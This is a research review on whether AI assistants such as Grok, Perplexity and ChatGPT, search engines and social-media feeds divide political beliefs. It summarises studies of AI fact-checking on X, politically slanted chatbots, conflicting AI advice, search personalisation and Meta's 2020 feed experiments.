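Professional fact-checkers agreed with each other on only 64% of the ratings, so that is a more sensible target for the assistants than 100%. Both assistants fell significantly short of it, but the sample of 100 posts was too small to show which was better. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the account on X did, and about as often as fact-checkers agree with one another. Some of Grok's shortfall therefore seems to come from how X deployed it.

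The researchers then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. The assistants' fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, while naming Perplexity had no such effect.

Grok's reputation may affect who favours it more than its answers do. *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of perceived bias, co-written by its author, in which Americans judged Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing of any major model released by late summer 2025. During roughly the same months, Republicans on X favoured Grok, while Democrats favoured its rival. People may have been reacting to Grok's owner, Elon Musk, though the first finding concerns opinions on political issues and the second concerns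 verdicts on individual posts.

Partisan differences in who asks an assistant questions do not fully carry over to who reads its answers. Grok replies in public, so a Democrat who would never consult it can still see its answer under a post.

These replies may be displacing Community Notes, a programme in which X users write and rate corrections that appear on the post for everyone. Zhou and Hou used the trend of the previous three months to estimate what would have happened without Grok. Indicator reports that they found requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell after its launch. Renault and colleagues also saw a drop in proposed notes, but do not claim that Grok caused it.

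### Chatbots with an open slant

A named product's owner and reputation can affect how people respond to it. To study political slant more directly, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two chatbots, both on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, and the other had the equivalent right-leaning restrictions and instructions. Both had to cite a fact-checking organisation where possible. Participants saw examples of each chatbot's sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one.

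In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them true, on a five-point scale. They discussed four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, then rated each again. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
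|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Whether the chatbot shared the participant's politics made little difference, except for true headlines that favoured the other side. When a chatbot correctly confirmed one of these, trust rose less if the participant saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as somewhere between close and distant. There was no such pattern for false headlines.

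Part of the overall change may come from the study's design, because no group rated the headlines twice without talking to a chatbot. People who have just received a verdict may also feel they are supposed to change their rating. Both problems apply equally to the two chatbots, so neither explains why slant mattered so little.

The result may not hold for assistants that differ more. Despite their slants, both chatbots labelled at least 80% of headlines correctly, so they usually gave the same verdict. Judging by the first two rows of the table, if one had called a true headline true and the other had called it false, their users would have ended up almost two points apart on a five-point scale. On X, Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other this directly on more than one post in eight.

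Because people are willing to follow wrong verdicts, a poor fact-checker can do harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), 2,159 Americans judged 40 headlines, some with the help of ChatGPT's fact-checks. On average, the fact-checks did not make them better at telling true headlines from false ones. He and colleagues note that ChatGPT at the time labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true and had no web search. Their own chatbots were much more accurate, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

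When participants could choose, most liberals and conservatives picked the chatbot closer to their politics, but liberals did so more often. The left-leaning chatbot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, which relied on outlets such as MSNBC and The Huffington Post. The source lists may have influenced this, since a conservative who likes Fox News might still not want a fact-check based on Breitbart or Newsmax.

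*AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans of all political leanings say they do not want an AI that keeps them in an echo chamber. Their choices in the experiment only partly match this. Someone can sincerely want a fair assistant and still believe that their own side's sources are the fair ones.

### Party and everyday use

In ordinary use, party seems to have much less to do with which assistant people choose. EMI Research Solutions' *From I've Heard of That to I Use It*, a market-research survey, found that 56% of Republicans, 51% of Democrats and 49% of independents had recently used ChatGPT. The main products ranked in the same order across political groups. Even if Republicans are moving to Grok, most evidently still use ChatGPT.

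Grok also has too few users to sort the public by party on its own. In a March 2026 survey of 2,021 adults for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) found that 5% had used Grok in the past week, compared with 31% for ChatGPT and 21% for Gemini. Even if every Grok user were a Republican, most Republicans would use another assistant or none.

Habit and convenience can matter more than politics. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 73% of people who used dedicated AI platforms on Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones. The difference is 24 points, compared with five points between the two parties in ChatGPT use. Google makes both Android and Gemini, and PYMNTS attributes the gap between phones mainly to default placement. ChatGPT use also varies by age. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across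 age groups* (2026), 61% of adults under 30 said they used it, compared with 19% of those 65 and over.

Democrats and Republicans also differ little in whether they would consult AI about politics. caucusai found that 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said they were very unlikely to use it to learn about candidates. In Verasight's polling, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

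Sorting is stronger among people who work in politics. The newsletter article *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports a survey of US campaign professionals in which Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and almost all Grok users were Republicans. This may be partly because the two groups use AI for different work. Republicans used it to create content at about twice the Democrats' rate, and some assistants suit that better than others. Campaign staff also have professional reasons to care which company they deal with, so they may be a poor guide to how voters will behave.

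Together, these surveys suggest that people's politics affect which assistant they choose when they want it for an openly political purpose, but only slightly otherwise. Most people would then be putting their political questions to an assistant they had chosen for other reasons. None of the surveys directly compares the assistants that Democrats and Republicans use for political questions outside X, so this remains an inference.

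### How many people use more than one

Someone who uses several assistants may notice when they disagree. Pew Research Center's figures for individual chatbots imply that the average user has tried more than two. The average over a single week is lower, at about 1.7 services per user, because half of adults in the Ipsos survey had used an AI service and the shares using each service add up to 85%.

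Even that overstates how many assistants people deliberately consult, because many people's second assistant is one that appears on a page they were already visiting. Only 39% of Gemini's weekly users had gone to the chatbot and typed a question, while 47% had seen an AI summary above Google's search results (respondents could give more than one answer). For Meta AI, only 21% had gone to the chatbot.

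Data on what people use each assistant for are a little more informative. Among the consumers PYMNTS surveyed, 70% used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% used Gemini, so at least 30% used both. By the same reasoning, at least 23% used both for planning travel and at least 20% for managing money. People could still have asked each assistant about different things.

Almost everyone has a search engine as a second source. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports a 95% overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google. But no survey mentioned here measures how often people put the same question to two assistants, or to an assistant and a search engine, so the share who compare answers could be far below the share who use several products.

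### When the answers conflict

A person who gets two conflicting answers might check further, keep the answer they prefer or trust both less. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In its main experiment, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Some predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. Each participant gave an answer, read the advice, and then gave a final answer.

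The advisers were simple statistical models rather than chatbots, although GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of the three advisers.

| Task | Advisers' majority | Switched when the majority was right | Kept own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
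| Income | unanimous | 90% | 21% |
| Income | split 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | unanimous | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | split 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | unanimous | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | split 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

When the advisers disagreed, people mostly stuck with what they already thought, which helped only when they were already right. In the income task, disagreement changed the behavior of people who had initially differed from the majority much more than it changed their accuracy. They ended up right 51% of the time after split advice and 57% after unanimous advice.

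The same tendency could matter a great deal in politics. If two assistants contradict each other about a claim, a partisan who already believes it may feel free to keep believing it. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had no side to defend, so their experiment cannot show whether people would favour the answer that suits their party.

With five advisers, a 4–1 majority improved people's accuracy on all three tasks, but a 3–2 majority did not improve it on any. Tsuchiya and Baba think that the near-even split confused people. There is another possible reason, which is that a narrow majority has little to offer. Suppose the advisers are independent, each is right with probability p, and neither answer is more likely in advance. The chance that the majority is right then depends only on its lead, m, over the minority:

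chance that the majority is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^m)

If advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous panel of five is right 99% of the time and a 4–1 majority 93%. A 3–2 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser, because two votes on each side cancel out. Participants were right 64% of the time without advice, so they had little to gain from following a 3–2 majority. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2–1 majority also leads by one vote and did improve accuracy.

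Agreement was at least some evidence of being right in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, but not in the next one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that had assessed both the photos and the specifications. The AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not its two assessments agreed. Some participants saw only the overall advice, and others also saw the two assessments.

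| | Advice only | Advice and both assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agreed: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments conflicted: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments conflicted: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing two assessments agree made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, while seeing them conflict had no effect. Agreement is usually a good sign, as Kohli's results for nine models show, so it was reasonable for participants to find it reassuring. But both assessments came from the same model, and people seem to have treated them as two separate opinions. The figures for wrong advice are less certain than those for correct advice because they rest on only eight cars of each kind.

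Other research has found that conflict does lower trust. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Mishra and colleagues had people judge movie reviews with advice from an AI and, in some conditions, a second opinion from another person. When the second opinion contradicted the AI, people relied less on the AI, whether or not it was right. They may react differently when the second adviser is also an AI.

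*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself. Such a contradiction shows readers where the reasoning fails. Two assistants that disagree may therefore be more useful when they give their reasons than when they just answer "true" and "false", which shows only that one of them is wrong.

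Of the three responses to conflict between assistants, checking elsewhere is the least studied. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* looked for sources to verify answers. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compared ways of showing how unsure a model is, found that marking uncertainty for individual relationships stated in an answer made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking. Showing disagreement could also reduce checking if people think comparing assistants is enough.

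A model that expresses doubt may also lower trust in true and false claims alike. When the chatbots built by He and colleagues called a headline unverifiable, trust in false headlines fell by about half a point or more in both experiments. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 points in the first experiment but rose by 0.19 in the second.

### Showing several answers together

Some products let users compare answers from different models. TeamAI sends one prompt to several language models at once and shows their answers side by side, according to Tsuchiya and Baba. On X, users can make a rougher comparison by tagging both Grok and Perplexity under the same post.

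The best evidence on whether such displays improve accuracy comes from Tsuchiya and Baba's simulated advisers. Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%, but there was no significant gain on reoffending. With five advisers, accuracy was not significantly higher than with one on any task, even though five votes contain more information than three. In a follow-up with three advisers, a more human tone made the advice seem more useful on some tasks but did not improve performance on average.

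These gains are modest, and commercial side-by-side tools might produce larger or smaller ones. People using these tools read several long answers of varying quality, rather than short predictions from equally accurate advisers. They also choose which questions to compare, and may mostly compare answers when they already have doubts.

A side-by-side display will often show disagreement even if every model is good. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in about 61% of cases, though the majority is almost certain to be right. With five advisers who are each right 80% of the time, at least one disagrees with the others 67% of the time. Someone who takes any disagreement as a sign that nobody knows the answer would discard many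 good answers.

Real models share mistakes, so they will probably split less often than this. A display that counts five similar models as five votes could mislead people most when all five agree, so users would also need to know how often those models are wrong together.

Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three kinds of display. One shows each verdict separately, another adds the margin and an estimate of confidence, and the third gives a single combined answer with the individual verdicts available underneath. They would keep a minority's warning of a serious risk visible, for example if one model out of five flags a possible cancer on a scan. They would not combine answers to questions of value, because a single verdict would hide a disagreement the user ought to know about.

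## Did search engines divide what people believe?

People had similar worries about search engines long before AI assistants existed. In his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that personalised services would show each person what an algorithm predicted they would want and hide the rest. In one of his examples, from the Egyptian revolution that year, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got travel agencies.

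In a filter bubble, an algorithm narrows what people see, whereas in an *echo chamber*, people narrow it themselves through the sites they visit and the words they search for.

A filter bubble can divide the public only if search results differ between users, the differences follow users' existing views, and reading different results changes what people believe. Researchers have found some evidence that results differ between users, but very little that the differences follow users' views. The evidence that reading different results changes beliefs comes from short experiments.

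### How much results differed between users

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, reports an experiment in which 200 Google users and 100 Bing users ran 80 searches each. Two new accounts with almost no history ran each search at the same time as the participant. The study used the differences between those two accounts' results as the chance level and, like the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. Personalisation affected 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing, or between one and two results on a page of ten. The top results changed least.

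Political searches were among the most personalised, including "human rights" on Google and "abortion" and "tax cuts" on Bing. But when the researchers examined the most personalised Google results by hand, they found that most of the differences came from location rather than a filter bubble. For example, people who searched for a chain of shops got links to different branches.

To find out what else mattered, Hannák and colleagues created accounts that differed in a single feature and had them run 120 searches a day for 30 days. Only location and being logged in measurably changed the results. Age, gender, and search and browsing histories typical of different income or ethnic groups did not.

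These results date from 2012 and 2013, and none of the invented histories represented a political party, so they test Pariser's idea only indirectly. The 11.7% may also be too low, because the participants had to use an unencrypted version of Google that switched off some personalisation.

*You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites research on academic searches that found a much larger effect, with only 53% of results appearing both with and without personalisation. However, the tools used to remove personalisation also hide the user's location, so the gap does not show how much Google adapted results to a person's interests.

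### What people were shown and what they chose

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; later published in Nature) is the most direct test of Pariser's idea. Around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the Google results they saw, about 333,000 pages. The researchers also recorded which results people opened and which news sites they visited, through Google or otherwise.

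Each news site's score runs from −1, if only Democrats had shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only Republicans had. The table shows the gap on this scale between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited online | 0.206 | 0.134 |

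Google showed the two partisan groups nearly the same mix of outlets. In 2020, the gap between the groups' results was about 2% of the scale, and some of it arose because people of different ages and parties searched for different things. The gap in the news the groups opened was more than twice as large. Most of the partisan difference therefore came from users' choices, which fits an echo chamber better than a filter bubble.

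The study could miss important differences in what people read because it scored whole sites rather than articles. A Washington Post article on the benefits of nuclear power and another on its risks would get the same score. The study also covered only desktop computers, and its participants had agreed to let researchers watch them browse.

Google may have made the audiences of news sites more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. The variance averaged 3.59 among people who arrived through Google and 2.92 among those who came another way. A filter bubble would produce the opposite result, although people may use search for different kinds of news than they read by habit.

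### Different engines, different links

Differences between search engines are a closer precedent for assistants that disagree. For *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19* (2020), Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa had 200 automated browsers search for "coronavirus" on six engines on February 26, 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The browsers searched at the same moment and had no history, so personalisation could not explain any differences in their results.

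The results were less than 25% alike for every pair of engines except DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which shared almost half. Google and DuckDuckGo shared almost none. On the Jaccard index, one of the measures used, two lists of 50 results that are 25% alike have 20 in common.

The engines also returned different mixes of sources. Health organisations supplied almost half of Bing's 20 most frequent English results but less than a quarter of Google's, where government websites were more prominent. The top results on the Russian engine Yandex included coronavirusleaks.com. Two identical browsers using the same engine often got different results, or the same results in a different order, though the top ten on Google and Bing were fairly stable.

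*The Matter of Chance* (2021), a similar audit by the same team, covered the 2020 US presidential primaries. It compared unpersonalised results from six engines for "us elections" and for the names of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders. The team had also searched for "US elections" during the COVID-19 study and found the results less volatile than those for "coronavirus", possibly because the virus was such a new subject. Search results on established political topics may therefore be somewhat steadier than the COVID-19 figures suggest.

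The differences between search engines on COVID-19 were in the links they returned, so they aren't directly comparable to disagreements between AI models, even though they look larger. Two engines can share no links and still give people the same facts, for example if one links to CNN and the other to the World Health Organization. But when two AI assistants give opposite answers about whether a claim is true, their users receive contradictory information. Neither study measured what people believed after searching, so the differences between engines are not evidence that the engines divided the public.

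Search engines also had little opportunity to divide what people believe, because most people never saw what Bing or Yandex did differently. Google handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China, and no other engine has more than 4%, according to Epstein and Li (2024) in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*

### How the question narrows the answer

A search engine that treats everyone alike can still give people with different beliefs different results, because they type different search terms. Using Google's data, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that after the 2020 presidential election, Google users in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won". They then ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants to examine the effects of such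 search habits.

In one study, people gave their views on topics such as nuclear energy and bitcoin, then wrote the search they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the searches leaned to one side, and they tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). When people chose a food or drink they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had been looking for confirmation, so most of this leaning seems to be unintentional.

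Leung and Urminsky next randomly assigned people to opposite searches, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Some used Google, and others read ChatGPT's answer (from GPT-3.5) to the same search terms. The table shows the difference in beliefs afterwards, in standard deviations, between people assigned opposite searches.

| Topic | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, good or bad | 1.39 | 0.50 |
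| Gas prices, up or down | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates, up or down | 0.29 | 0.53 |

ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the opposing view but still shifted people's beliefs by about half a standard deviation. Their effect was much smaller than that of Google's results on nuclear energy, but larger on crime. In a separate test on caffeine, people who thought they had made different searches but saw identical results ended up with the same beliefs, so the results caused the effect rather than the wording of the search.

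What people search for can also affect their behaviour. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those told to search for the benefits of caffeine took home a caffeinated energy drink afterwards, compared with 36% of those told to search for its risks.

These experiments probably exaggerate how much narrow questions divide people in daily life, because they compared opposite searches, while most people's own searches lean only slightly or not at all. A more realistic experiment had 751 people either write their own search about caffeine or use a balanced one. Most of the original difference between people's beliefs remained either way, but the balanced search reduced it somewhat more. For every point that separated two people's beliefs beforehand, 0.64 points remained after their own searches and 0.55 after the balanced one.

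Asking users to correct the problem themselves did not work well. A second search did not weaken the link between earlier and later beliefs, though only 130 people took part in that test. Asking people, before they searched, to imagine using the opposite search term roughly halved the difference between the two groups.

Broadening the answers was more effective. To study beliefs about whether mental abilities decline with age, Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on ChatGPT, both of which gave answers of about 250 words. One gave the most relevant answer to the person's question, and the other gave several perspectives with arguments on both sides. People who got the broader answers had more positive views of ageing afterwards (3.98 compared with 3.40) and found the answers just as useful and relevant.

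The higher average alone does not show that people who had disagreed came closer together, since everyone could have moved up by the same amount. The caffeine experiment is better evidence that they did. But an assistant could clearly give broader answers without annoying its users, and the AI version of Bing already did so in some cases. When Leung and Urminsky typed "nuclear energy is good", it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons" instead. It did not do this consistently, and narrow questions about caffeine still moved people's beliefs.

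Broader search results have drawbacks too. Someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours does not need its height, and broadening a search on a subject full of false claims could introduce some people to those claims. Leung and Urminsky also mostly avoided partisan topics. For example, they described the debate about age and leadership without naming President Biden, so that participants would not answer as supporters of a party. People with strong political views may ignore the parts of a broad answer that they dislike.

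### Looking up a false story

Media literacy guides often tell people to check a suspicious story by searching for it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with popular news articles, most of them only two or three days old. Six professional fact-checkers rated each article. Participants also rated the articles, with or without encouragement to search online first.

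The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who called an article true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
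| 5. Separate groups, using Google | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

The evidence is less clear on whether searching made people worse at telling true articles from false ones. In the two experiments with separate groups, searching raised belief in true articles at least as much as in false ones, so people became more believing in general. The results were worse in the other three experiments, but those had no group that rated an article twice without searching in between, and some people may change their answer simply because they are asked again.

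Aslett and colleagues suggest that people fall into *data voids*, subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable material. A new false story often has a distinctive phrase that only unreliable sites use. One article in the fifth experiment warned of an "engineered famine". Searches with both words returned at least one unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did.

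Results varied with the wording of the search. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Only about 9% of searches were of this kind, and people with weaker digital skills were more likely to make them. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site. In everyday use, Robertson and colleagues found one on only about 2% of Google result pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020, so Google can be reliable on average and still often show unreliable sites to people checking a false article.

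Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This supports the explanation that unreliable results caused the rise, but doesn't prove it, because people who get unreliable results may differ in other ways from those who get reliable ones.

Searching online does not always make people more likely to believe misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched a misleading video about the virus and found it less credible after searching online. The sample was small, and a search about a well-known claim may turn up more corrections than a search about a newly published article.

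### Rankings and undecided voters

The order of search results can also influence people. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, those results came from five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and the shift reached 80% in some groups. The same paper suggests that rank matters so much because most searches are for simple facts, for which the top result is nearly always right, so people learn to trust it on other questions too.

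Epstein and Li repeated the procedure on three subjects other than elections: AI, fracking, and whether people are born gay. They accepted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the subject. Participants read a short case for each side, chose a side, then spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation of Google with 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages ordered from most in favour to most against, a second saw the reverse order, and a control group saw the two sides alternate. After the search, the number of people choosing the side ranked first rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexual orientation.

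These percentages are relative to the number of people who already chose the favoured side. In the AI experiment, 124 of the 246 people who saw biased rankings chose that side beforehand and 155 did afterwards. The number of supporters rose by 25%, but their share of the group rose by about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. This is still a large effect for 15 minutes of reading.

The conditions also favoured a large effect. People with firm opinions could not take part, the web pages that most strongly supported one side came first, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Real voters hear about candidates from many other sources over several months. Epstein led both the original work and this replication, and the participants answered in 2016, so the results are not an independent confirmation. They make it hard to doubt that rankings can influence undecided people,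 but give little idea of how large that influence is in an actual election.

Even a strong ranking effect would not necessarily divide people. If the dominant search engine favoured one candidate in everyone's results, it would push undecided voters in the same direction, which would be a serious problem for democracy but a different one from polarization. Rankings would push people apart only if they differed by political side, and Robertson and colleagues found that on Google they hardly did.

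### From a list of links to one answer

Partisans can choose among outlets on a page of search results, and they evidently do. An assistant reads the sources and writes a single answer, so it makes much of that choice for them. This could bring their beliefs closer together, since a Democrat and a Republican who receive the same summary cannot each read only the headline they like. But they can still choose their assistant, or keep asking until they get an answer they like better.

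The single answer also removes a safeguard. On a page of ten links, a misleading result may sit next to one that contradicts it, and a person who never clicks still sees both headlines. An assistant that relies on the misleading source may leave no sign that others disagree. Personalisation could matter more for the same reason. Changing one link in ten leaves the rest of the page intact, whereas changing a verdict leaves nothing to compare it with. (So far, ChatGPT's memory seems to have had only a small effect on the political slant of its answers.)

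*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes experiments that gave voters a single answer, either in a box above search results or from a simulated version of Amazon's Alexa, and calls this "a powerful new form of influence". As in the ranking experiments, the participants were undecided.

Narrow questions are a problem with assistants as well as search engines, as the ChatGPT experiment shows. Data voids probably are too, because an assistant that searches the web for a new rumour may find the same unreliable pages a person would. Full Fact's tests of breaking news suggest this happens. But an assistant, unlike a list of links, can warn users that it found no trustworthy source.

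Use of AI assistants is also less concentrated than use of search engines was. Nearly everyone used Google, so even large differences between search engines affected few people. In Pew's February survey, Gemini had more than half as many users as ChatGPT, so a difference between those two affects many more people than a difference between Google and Bing ever did.

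## Did recommendation algorithms divide what people believe?

Social media feeds have more opportunity to shape what people see than search engines, which respond to queries, because feeds show people posts they never asked for, in an order that an algorithm chooses. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed people's feeds for three months without measurably changing their political attitudes. Two experiments on X did change attitudes, one of them within ten days.

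### How ranking by engagement could polarize

Feeds used to show posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Most platforms now rank posts by predicted *engagement*. For each post, the system estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it, combines these estimates into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

Ranking posts by how likely a person is to like them can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose someone likes 12% of the posts they see from their own political side and 10% of those from the other side. A feed that ranked posts only by those probabilities would put every post from their own side above every post from the other. The person would then rarely see the other side's posts, and the system would get little evidence that the person sometimes likes them. Real feeds use many more signals, so the effect should be weaker.

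*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025) describes this engagement loop and a second explanation, that feeds polarize people by showing them polarizing posts. Angry posts could make people more hostile even if they came equally from both sides. Showing people more from the other side should therefore help if the loop is the cause, but could make things worse if the angry posts are.

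In their data from X, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but political posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms got no more than moderate ones. Ranking by engagement would therefore spread hostile posts mainly by spreading political posts in general.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential campaign, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a team of academics run experiments on its users' feeds. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

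From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others with the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). In a second experiment, Guess's team removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Over the same three months, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues used a sample of 23,377 Facebook users to test the effect of ranking everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in the feed (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

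The table shows where the posts in people's Facebook feeds came from. The remainder came from sources with no clear lean.

| Feed | Like-minded sources | Sources from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% |

People saw 2.6 like-minded posts for every post from the other side, both with the usual algorithm and with a chronological feed. The algorithm showed people more posts from partisan sources on both sides, but it did not tilt the balance towards their own side. At least in the short run, the imbalance came from whom people had chosen to follow, which does not fit the engagement loop well. Only the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed the ratio much, lowering it to 1.3.

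None of the three experiments measurably changed political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main outcomes, including feelings towards the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out an effect as large as 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. A change of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization or political knowledge. Removing reshared posts did seem to reduce people's knowledge of the news, because more of those posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

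The chronological feed changed several things at once, which makes the lack of an effect harder to interpret. On Facebook, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil posts by almost half, and these changes could have had opposite effects on attitudes. People also spent much less time on the platforms, and some spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, points out in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people bored by their feed may turn to cable television, which can also be polarizing.

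A chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for Facebook without an algorithm, because its effect depends on which posts are available to sort. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently.

Meta and the academics interpreted the results differently. Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the results add to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The project's academic leaders, Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said only that changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change attitudes (UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023)). They did not know why, but suggested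 that the experiment might have been too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people had other sources of information.

### Meta changed the algorithm during the study

In early November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Guess and colleagues did not report these measures, which changed the algorithm they were comparing with the chronological feed. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

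Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. If the emergency measures cut the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the study and didn't affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown 22% less than the chronological feed (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76). This estimate is rough, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. The measures also began about six weeks into the study, so the correction should probably be smaller.

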